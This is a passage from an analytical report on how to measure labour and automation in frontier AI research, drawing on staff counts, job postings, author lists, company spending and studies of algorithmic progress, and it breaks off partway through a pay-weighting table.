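Interviews rely on people's memory of how they spend their days. Chan and colleagues propose instead using software that records researchers' screens and AI that sorts the recordings into activities. Companies would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity and track these shares over the years.

Eight of the proposed categories are for ordinary research work:

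- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments and forming hypotheses
- running and monitoring experiments
- analysing results
- reading research papers
- designing model architectures and systems
- meetings and collaboration
- setting up infrastructure and tools

Another three are for work with AI: giving instructions to coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging AI's behaviour or output. Chan and colleagues say that a large shift of hours into this second group would be strong evidence of automation. Hours spent on review would also indicate how closely people supervise the AI.

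The list has no category specifically for collecting or improving data, so the hours of data staff would be scattered among coding, analysis and other categories. It also has none for deciding which projects get people and chips, so a manager who does this in a meeting would be recorded only as being in a meeting. Chan and colleagues propose a separate survey on how far AI is involved in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. That survey would usefully supplement the time log, since such decisions may take very few hours.

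They acknowledge several other limits. The software can't record someone solving a problem on a walk, or how tiring it is to check an AI's work. A change in company priorities can alter how people spend their time even when automation hasn't changed. Averages are hard to interpret when researchers differ in skill and in the problems they study. Employees may also object to software that watches their screens, and detailed figures could reveal a company's strategy to its rivals.

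In March 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed writing and deploying this software as work to be done. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release about automated research, and Toner and colleagues describe those releases as patchy. Companies have little incentive to collect the harder measurements and may select those that attract investors. The transparency rules passed by the EU and California do little to change this.

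### The problem of weights

Even a complete task list with an accurate time log would not show how much progress depends on each task. The simplest approach is to weight every task equally and report the share that AI has automated, but that share depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI does 30 of 60 tasks, the share is 50 per cent. Splitting ten of the remaining tasks in two lowers it to 43 per cent, although nothing has changed at any lab. Epoch AI divides tasks involving taste more finely, which is useful for tracking them but would give them extra weight in a simple count.

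Weighting by hours avoids this problem but creates another, because automation changes the hours. Suppose an engineer spends 20 of her 40 hours a week coding. AI then reduces this to 2 hours of writing instructions and checking the results, and she spends the other 18 on new work. Measured by hours, coding has fallen from 50 per cent of her job to 5 per cent. An index based on the latest time log would therefore give the least weight to the tasks that AI had automated most.

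Ideally, each task's weight would reflect how much faster progress would go if people or AI did that task faster or better. In the sparse attention project, the scientist spent a week on the idea and the engineer spent three months, or 13 weeks, on the code. Suppose the team does these steps one after the other and one idea in five works, so it has a success every 70 weeks on average. Halving the coding time would cut that to 37.5 weeks, and choosing ideas well enough that two in five work would cut it to 35. Better judgement in choosing ideas, which takes 7 per cent of the time, would therefore help slightly more than halving the coding time, which makes up the rest.

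But if AI did all the coding instantly, the team would have a success every five weeks, as long as it had enough ideas and computing power. The value of speeding up one task depends on how fast the others already are, so any fixed set of weights will soon become inaccurate.

Owen suggests studying whole projects, for example by measuring how much existing AI tools speed up small pieces of research. This would capture the combined effect of all the tasks without the need to weight them. Small projects are more affordable to study, but they involve little infrastructure work, so the results might provide very little information about labs where hundreds of people keep the clusters running.

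## Headcounts, author lists and spending at AI companies

Outsiders estimate the number of technical staff at a frontier lab from staff totals, job adverts, the names on technical reports, and financial accounts, which companies publish or insiders share with journalists. Companies produce this material for investors, job applicants and readers of their research, and none of it gives the number of technical staff directly.

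### Staff totals

The obvious starting point for staff totals is Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a free database of revenue, funding, staff and computing costs at eleven developers. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent employees and excludes part-time data contractors, so its totals are close to the payroll count. It takes the numbers from company statements and the press, and warns that they do not always measure the same thing. For example, its figure of 52 for OpenAI in 2016 comes from a tax form that gives the number of people employed during the calendar year. That total would presumably include someone who left in March, whom a count on 31 December would miss.

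The companies were small until recently. In 2023, according to The Information, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770 later in the year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, an essay from 2025, combined press reports with estimates from market research firms to get longer trends, and compared two of them with the trends in Epoch AI's data:

| | Staff in 2025 | Growth per year | Growth per year on Epoch AI's data |
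|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 7,400 | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic | about 2,300 | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,700 | 1.4-fold | not given |

The two sources differ widely on OpenAI's size. On Epoch AI's data, OpenAI would not reach 7,400 employees until 2027, which implies that it had between 2,500 and 3,000 in the second half of 2025. The market research firms therefore put its headcount at roughly two and a half times the figure from press reports. The ranking of companies also differs. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* described OpenAI and Anthropic as having far fewer staff than Google DeepMind in 2025, while the figures in the table put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind.

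The lower number for OpenAI is probably more accurate. The market research firms do not publish their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, and a profile may belong to a contractor or to someone who left and never updated it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. Overcounting affects growth rates less, because a firm that overcounts by the same proportion every year still gets the growth right. But some estimates give only a year, and *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that the choice of date within the year could change the growth rate by 0.4, so a doubling could become a 1.6-fold or 2.4-fold rise.

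A better estimate of Anthropic's headcount comes from the prospectus for its stock market listing in late 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million the year before. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, 1,206 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, so the 2025 figure was about $2.5 billion. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion for the last quarter. Revenue over the twelve months was therefore about $35 billion, which at $6.6 million per employee implies about 5,300 employees.

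The same calculation for the year before gives 1,800 to 2,100 staff, depending on how much of the small 2024 revenue came in the last quarter. So Anthropic's staff grew 2.5- to 3-fold in a year, which fits the earlier trend. Anthropic may have divided by its average staff over the year, in which case its year-end headcount was higher.

Companies rarely disclose this much. Epoch AI usually has newer figures for revenue than for staff, so it assumes that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. It also warns that a number in the press may be months old. The growth assumption is reasonable for a rough estimate of revenue per employee, but bad for detecting whether AI is replacing people. If a lab stopped hiring because AI did the work, its estimated headcount would keep rising until somebody reported a new figure.

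Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's figure for Google covers only the staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division. It excludes some people who work on AI elsewhere in Google. It also excludes Google employees outside DeepMind who do support work for it, while OpenAI's headcount includes many people who do such work. Companies also differ in what they outsource. A lab that hires a cleaning company, a recruitment agency and a data firm has fewer employees than one that does all this work itself, even if their research is the same.

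None of these totals separates researchers from other staff, and a fixed percentage can't be used to estimate the number of researchers, because the mix of staff is changing. Job adverts give some idea of the direction of this change.

### Open roles

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the roles that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026 into categories. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market", meaning sales and related work. It includes engineers who help customers adopt AI, such as the "forward deployed engineers" who work on a client's own systems.

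| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Everything else, March 2026 | 57% | 65% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, and it would contain most of the technical openings. It covers product engineers, infrastructure engineers, chip designers, lawyers, accountants and others. It may also include some research engineers, since one of the adverts was for a research engineer to get models running on a portable device for OpenAI's consumer hardware project. The technical share of openings would be 69 per cent at Anthropic and 72 per cent at OpenAI if everyone in this row did technical work on AI systems, and 12 and 7 per cent if nobody did. The true shares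 are well inside those limits, but the range cannot be narrowed much from the published shares.

Two less careful counts do separate some of these groups. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to sort job adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It has separate categories for infrastructure (compute, scaling and platform engineering), engineers who build products for users, and hardware. Research made up 36 per cent of openings at DeepMind, where Google does most of the selling. Go-to-market roles made up about 40 per cent at Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Denain and Hutcheson's figures. OpenAI had only seven research adverts, against 31 for product engineers.

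The sorting was not entirely reliable. It showed hardware roles only at DeepMind, but the article also mentions OpenAI's search for camera engineers, and Denain and Hutcheson found 21 chip roles and 15 consumer device roles at OpenAI.

The other count comes from an anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, which classified 3,156 roles at 25 labs in May 2026. It found 195 go-to-market roles at OpenAI, 29 per cent of the company's total and close to the 28 per cent from March. It also found 60 roles in hardware and 70 in model infrastructure. The infrastructure roles made up about 10 per cent of OpenAI's openings, more than the research share two months earlier. An anonymous count is weak evidence, and its categories may not match Denain and Hutcheson's. But it suggests that counting infrastructure engineers as research labour could more than double the number of research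 jobs OpenAI appears to be offering.

These shares describe the people a company wants to add, who may be quite different from the people it already has, so they don't show that only 7 per cent of OpenAI's staff do research. If a quarter of Anthropic's 1,900 or so employees in late 2025 were researchers (an invented figure), and so were 12 per cent of the 3,400 it added over the next year, the number of researchers would have risen from 475 to about 880. They would then be 17 per cent of the staff, which is more than their share of the adverts. Total staff would have grown 2.8-fold, while the number of researchers would have grown 1.9-fold.

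The adverts are a rough guide even to hiring. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Some openings only replace people who have left. Companies also fill posts through internal moves, private contacts and buying start-ups for their staff, according to the newsletter article. Labs probably recruit well-known scientists privately and salespeople through adverts, in which case research roles make up a smaller share of adverts than of hires.

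Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Epoch was still updating in November 2026. Researchers can use it to see how long an advert stays up and when a company starts or stops looking for a type of worker. If a lab withdrew most of its adverts for research engineers while still hiring scientists, the cause could be automation, but it could equally be that the lab had filled the posts. Researchers investigating the change would therefore also need to know how many engineers the lab employs.

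### Names on technical reports

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a technical report that names the people who worked on the model. These lists are useful because they include contributors from any department. But companies group the names in different ways, and each grouping is suited to a different question.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the most useful source on infrastructure work. OpenAI grouped contributors by area, such as pretraining, vision and deployment, and then by the work they did. The pretraining section has separate credits for scaling the computing cluster, preparing data, checking that the hardware gave correct results, and "training run babysitting", a task that one of Owen's interviewees found very labour-intensive. OpenAI also named team leads and managers, and some people in legal, finance and communications roles. A reader could reasonably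 estimate the number of technical contributors from this list.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists its contributors in three groups: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. Unusually, it credits data annotators by name as a separate group. But it puts scientists and infrastructure engineers together in the first group, so readers cannot use the list to separate the narrow count from the technical one.

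Google's *Gemini* (2023) ranks people mainly by responsibility, as leads, core contributors or contributors, and separately credits those who organised the programme and set its technical direction. This shows who managed the work but not what kind of work each person did, since a "core contributor" could be a mathematician or someone who repaired training runs.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) groups names by how long people worked on Llama 3. Core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, and contributors for at least a fifth. These thresholds help estimate full-time equivalents. If a one-year project had 100 core contributors and 200 contributors, and all of them worked full time while they were on it, they would supply between 107 and 233 full-time equivalents, compared with a plain count of 300 names. The list has no job categories, though,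 so readers can't tell from it how many of the people were scientists.

Each of the four lists covers work on one model or family of models. A scientist who spent the year on an idea for the next model may not appear, and neither may one whose ten experiments all failed. The example lab's sparse attention team could be missing for either reason, although a count of research labour should include it. Outside contractors who wrote or graded examples are also mostly absent, so even a long list falls far short of the extended count.

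Author lists can also help to estimate costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the people credited on each model, estimated how much of their time went into it, and multiplied that by their likely pay, including shares. They found that research and development staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing each of GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, and that computing hardware accounted for most of the rest.

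The estimate of people's time is the weak step. Someone counted as working on a model for a fifth of a year adds a fifth as much to the estimated cost as someone counted for the full year, and most author lists do not show how long each person worked. Pay is also uncertain, because shares in a fast-growing private company are hard to value. The range of 29 to 49 per cent therefore suggests that staff were a major cost of these models, comparable with chips, but it is not a precise share.

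### What companies spend on staff

Company accounts don't require guesses about how people spend their time, but they cover the whole business. Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at three companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

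| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |

The staff row covers salespeople and accountants as well as researchers, so research staff must have cost less than 15 per cent of the total at MiniMax and less than 23 per cent at Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues' range is much higher, at 29 to 49 per cent, largely because they left the costs of serving customers, marketing and other business activities out of the total. Staff make up 25 per cent of combined spending on staff and R&D computing at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai, just below that range. These figures slightly overestimate the share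 for research staff because they still include sales staff.

OpenAI's finances in 2022 were similar. According to a press report in Epoch AI's database, the company projected spending $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other costs. Staff therefore made up about 16 per cent of the projected total.

The Anthropic column is the least certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of the company's own projections and called the result somewhat speculative, and the company's prospectus has since shown that it was inaccurate. Daily Sabah reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which with revenue of $4.59 billion means costs of about $12.7 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that computing and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion of this. The remaining $5.4 billion is 42 per cent of costs and nearly twice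 Epoch AI's figure for staff and everything else.

Accounting may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI started from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often leave share-based pay out of that measure, but have to include it in an operating loss. At a company where engineers receive much of their pay in shares, the omitted amount could easily be billions of dollars.

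Spending is also a poor guide to how fast the workforce is growing. Anthropic's costs other than computing rose about eightfold, from about $1 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $8 billion in the first half of 2026. Yet the revenue figures above imply that its staff grew no more than threefold in a similar period. Either each employee became far more expensive, perhaps because the shares they received were worth more, or the company spent much more on things like marketing, legal costs and outside services.

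Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has also risen, by about 4-fold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's by about 3-fold a year. Anthropic's computing budget has therefore grown faster than its staff, so it has more computing power per employee than before. The share available for experiments depends on how much is used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that amount for Anthropic from the company's reported profit margin, treating everything Anthropic spent to earn its revenue as the cost of running models.

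### Data workers outside the company

Many of the people who write and grade training data work through firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit them and sell their work to labs. Almost none of these workers appear in the figures above. Epoch AI deliberately excludes part-time data contractors from its staff counts, and labs have no reason to include another firm's workers in their totals. These workers are also hard to find in job adverts, because the data firms do the recruiting.

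xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is a partial exception. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles there for people who produce or label data, and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. They take this as a sign that xAI prefers to keep the work in-house, while the others also use human labelling on a large scale but outsource it or recruit less visibly. An xAI employee who grades answers is thus part of the payroll count, and a contractor who grades the same answers for OpenAI is not. Comparing the two companies' staff totals would make xAI look better staffed, even if both bought the same number of hours.

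A few employees can also oversee a lot of outside work. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score) and manages relations with outside suppliers. If one team member oversees a supplier with 200 people writing tasks, the technical count goes up by one and the extended count by 201.

A lab's accounts include what it pays for data, whoever produces it, but usually within broader categories. OpenAI's 2022 projection combined data and computing in a single $416 million item, which included any payments for graders hired through an outside firm. An economist who used that item to measure computing would count human work as compute.

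The accounts allow a rough upper limit on the number of outside data workers in some cases. MiniMax's "other costs" came to $86 million in nine months. If they included all its outside data work, and the entire amount went to graders at $20 an hour, it would have paid for 4.3 million hours, or about 3,200 people working full-time over that period. At $100 an hour, a more plausible rate for doctors or mathematicians, it would have paid for about 640 people. The real numbers must be lower, because other costs include much besides data. Both hourly rates are invented, and they account for the entire fivefold gap between the estimates. Even with an exact figure for data spending, the number of workers would be unknown without a record of hours or pay.

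Labs could supply this record without naming anyone. Their suppliers bill them for the work, so they should at least know what they pay, and they could ask for total hours, with expert writers counted separately from routine graders.

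## Which kinds of work have produced AI progress

Headcounts and financial accounts show roughly how many people a lab employs and what they cost, but not whose work improved its models. If most of the improvement came from cleaner data or faster code, a count of research scientists would count the wrong people. Several researchers have tried to trace past gains to particular techniques, which gives some idea of whose jobs produced them. Scientists usually come up with new model designs, data staff with better filters for web pages, and infrastructure engineers with faster ways to run training jobs.

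### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as a residual, the part of model improvement that growth in computing power does not explain. A reduction in the compute needed for training therefore counts as algorithmic progress whether the lab invented a new attention method, removed bad training text or fixed a bug that had degraded every earlier run.

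The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict the next word in standard collections of text such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted several equations to the results. Their preferred one has this form:

Loss = (P / N^m) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (Q / D^n) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

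Loss is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters (its adjustable values), D is the amount of training text and Y is the publication date, counted from a reference year Y₀. P, Q, m and n are constants. The first term shrinks as models get bigger, and the second shrinks as they train on more text. Both also shrink with later publication dates, at rates a and b respectively.

This equation represents software only by the date, so a and b include the effect of anything that improved over those years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether later models needed less data because the data was better or because the algorithms made better use of it.

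"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which is usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, a model's initial training on a large body of text.

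Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later gave a higher estimate for the whole training process, of about 10-fold progress a year, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over three years, training would become 27 times as efficient at 3-fold progress a year, and 1,000 times as efficient at 10-fold.

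The 10-fold figure is a best guess, not the output of a fitted equation. Ho compared estimates from several teams, whose central values ran from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and allowed for post-training gains that mostly don't appear in public data. He is unsure whether progress has sped up, so the gap between the 3-fold and 10-fold figures is not evidence that it has.

Even the 3-fold figure is less certain than its original confidence interval implied. An updated dataset widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The method also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time, but the labs with the best software may also use the most compute, which makes the effects of software and compute hard to separate. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill of METR argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

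Some of the residual is compute that researchers did not count. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using about 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers typically count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like better software, even though training the large model also took compute.

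### Removing one technique at a time

An experiment can separate the effects of techniques that a residual combines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations, which remove one technique from a model and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The experiments used a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and varied its activation functions, how it represents word order, how it keeps internal values in a stable range, its learning-rate schedule and the optimiser that updates its parameters.

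Most of these changes saved less than half the compute, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they tested all the changes together. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, so these changes leave nearly all of it unexplained.

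Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the effect of scale could explain the rest. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, all with at most 29 million parameters. To match the performance that a modern transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the better performance that the transformer reaches with roughly 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 29 times as much. (The version of the paper that Anson Ho discussed in early 2026 gave 6.3 and 26 times.) The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

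They then extended the curves to about 10^22 operations, the level that the trend for notable AI models had reached by 2023, although the largest training runs used far more. At that level, the total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when researchers worked out that labs had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold. If every doubling counts equally, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of the total.

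The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also ran no experiments on datasets and included no innovations after 2023. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any particular total.

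That finding makes it harder to measure the contribution of research labour. Suppose a lab adopted the transformer in 2018, did no further research and bought more chips every year. Its algorithmic efficiency would still keep rising relative to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the algorithmic efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models rises 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. An economist who divided the 63 per cent by the number of researchers would be crediting them with gains that came from using more chips.

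### The argument that most progress comes from data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that a large part of the residual comes from better data. It notes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. It attributes nearly all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, and Qwen3 from huge numbers of synthetic maths, coding and multiple-choice questions.

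Millidge's other main evidence is how much labs spend on data. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from labs. The money pays for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and for copies of popular websites in which a model can practise using a browser. This spending shows that labs expect the data to be worth buying, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 also doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more data, and training on more text takes more compute.

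Steven Byrnes, who calls himself no expert on training language models, objects to using this argument to explain the older estimates. In his essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026), he accepts that better data has improved models. But Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts, and Byrnes argues in the essay's comments that better training data helps only slightly with that. A million good maths questions, for example, will do little to improve a model's predictions about Wikipedia articles. If he is right, data can explain much of the progress on benchmarks since 2023 while explaining little of the 3-fold yearly gain before then.

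Data and algorithms are also hard to separate in principle. One reader of Byrnes's essay gives the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries a problem and software checks the answer. This training needs both the method and a collection of checkable problems, so the resulting gain cannot be credited to either one alone.

Some of the gain from data may also apply to fewer tasks than it seems to. Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled him for an exam since birth, and expects that Llama 2 knows more than they do about obscure forum posts from 2008. Labs reasonably care more about maths than about old forums. But if a lab buys questions that resemble a benchmark, the compute it saves on that benchmark will overstate what it saves on other work.

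### A direct test of training data

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

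At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a scrape of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

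The gains from the new text and the new recipe overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues' gains did. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The credit for each change therefore depends on which one a lab adopts first. The text gives a 12-fold gain if it comes first and a 4-fold gain if it comes second, while the recipe gives 3.7-fold if first and 1.25-fold if second. If every doubling counts equally, data's share of the joint gain is between half and nine-tenths.

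This is good evidence that data work matters at least as much as model design for small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and wastes much of it on bad text, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab with a huge computing budget would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. An earlier study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, which used 10 to 1,000 times their largest computing budget, found that most older web datasets were within 3-fold of one another. However, it claimed a 10-fold improvement for its own new dataset.

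The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text. Patel and Han think this is because such material hardly helps with easy questions in everyday English. The ranking could well be different on a coding test.

The 12-fold gain also provides little evidence about the contribution of outside contractors. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement came from people who extract, filter and sort text. At a lab, these would mostly be data staff and research engineers, who are included in the technical count. The experiment did not cover expert-written examples, synthetic data or reinforcement-learning environments, which make up much of what labs buy from data companies.

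For reinforcement learning, Ho cites a rough estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and maths benchmarks as they would have from a 10-fold increase in training compute. The estimate combines the effects of the training method and the practice problems, or environments. A lab could separate the two by training models with an old and a new method, each on old and new sets of environments, as Patel and Han did with text. Without such a test, the estimate does not show how much credit belongs to the people who build environments.

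### Infrastructure work and its ceilings

Infrastructure engineers mostly make each operation cheaper or faster, without changing how many operations a model needs. For example, FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention step on a chip, made some training set-ups about three times as fast, according to Byrnes. An efficiency measure based on money or training time would include this gain, but one based on operations would not, because the number of operations stays the same.

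This kind of improvement has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that runs one type of calculation on a chip. If it already runs at 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The gain for the whole project is usually smaller. If that kernel takes up 20 per cent of training time, doubling its speed would cut the total by only 10 per cent.

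Better learning algorithms and data have no such obvious maximum. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI could cause a burst of progress in the easily optimised parts of training, and that this progress would stall as those parts neared their limits. Byrnes thinks optimising a hasty first version might make it 20 times as fast, but that the gains cannot keep compounding for years on the same hardware.

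The hardware keeps changing, though, and every bigger cluster creates new problems. According to a comment under Byrnes's essay, large training systems achieved between 30 and 55 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed from 2019 to 2025, with no steady rise. The comment is a weak source, since the commenter says an AI system wrote most of it, but Byrnes found the pattern convincing. It would mean that engineers worked hard for six years to keep efficiency roughly constant while clusters grew enormously.

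The usual accounts would miss nearly all of that work. Byrnes imagines a lab whose efficiency falls from 60 to 40 per cent when it buys more chips, until its engineers restore it to 60. If the lab went from 1,000 chips to 2,000, its useful computing power would rise from 600 chips' worth to 800 without the engineers' work, and to 1,200 with it. The engineers would be responsible for two-thirds of the increase, but an economist who saw twice as many chips running at the same efficiency would record the whole increase as growth in compute.

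Byrnes prefers to count the efficiency that infrastructure engineers restore as part of compute, because counting it as algorithmic progress too would count the same gain twice. That makes sense for separating software from hardware, but it leaves the engineers' work out of a measure of labour. The omission could be large, since Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to scaling and the rest to algorithms.

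Byrnes also tries to account for one documented saving. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 the open-source project nanochat could match the model on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about one six-hundredth of the cost. The last column of the table follows the division of labour in the sparse attention project and does not come from Byrnes.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Who mostly does this work |
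|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold | Data staff, research engineers |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | Chip companies |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | Research scientists, research engineers |
| Optimised code | 2.5-fold | Infrastructure engineers, research engineers |

Byrnes chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. If it is roughly right, and again counting every doubling equally, data work produced about 45 per cent of the gain that did not come from hardware, learning algorithms 35 per cent and optimised code 20 per cent. The narrow count would then leave out the people behind most of the saving. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and one person can train a copy on a single machine, so the comparison involves almost none of the work of running a large cluster.

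### From techniques to people

All these studies assign gains to techniques, which does not show how much credit the inventors deserve. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gain up to 2023, but most of that gain appeared only when other people built clusters large enough to exploit the transformer. Dividing the gain between the eight inventors and the thousands of people who later scaled up their design would be arbitrary.

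Ablations also cover only techniques that worked, and finding those is a small part of what research staff do. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An engineer who runs the large experiments that rule out ten such ideas may contribute as much as a scientist who has one good idea, but ablations can't measure the engineer's contribution because it leaves no technique in the model to remove.

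Much routine work also can't be detected in the finished model. Chan and colleagues describe the monitoring of large training runs as relying on rules of thumb and quick interventions. If an engineer notices a fault and saves two weeks of training, the finished model is no more efficient than it would have been without the fault. The work of managers who stop two teams from running the same experiment can't be detected in the model either.

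Past gains are also a poor guide to the value of hiring more people. The Chinchilla correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at about 10^22 operations, but labs can make it only once. Filtering web text is similarly limited because Patel and Han were mostly comparing different selections from a fixed stock of pages. A lab that doubled its filtering team because data had produced the largest gains so far might find that the best pages were already in its training set.

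Suppose the new method in the sparse attention project cuts training compute by 30 per cent. An ablation would attribute this saving to attention, even if the team needed the data workers' test questions to discover that the first version had failed. The measured saving would be the same whether those questions took one person an afternoon or twenty people a year.

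## Adjusting headcount for skill, pay and team structure

A headcount gives every person's year of work the same weight, whether that person is a leading scientist or a new member of the data staff. Economists face the same problem when they add up a whole country's labour. They usually solve it by weighting each kind of worker by pay, which gives a total called effective labour.

### Weighting workers by pay

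The growth of effective labour is the sum, over all kinds of worker, of each group's share of total pay times its growth in number:

Growth in effective labour = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is a group's share of pay, g is the growth in its headcount, and n is the number of groups. The table applies this formula to the example lab's technical staff, using invented pay weights relative to a member of the data staff, whose weight is 1.

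| | Pay weight | Share of pay, year 1 | Growth in number | Share × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 3 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Research engineers | 2 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Infrastructure engineers | 1.5 | 15% | 140% | 21% |
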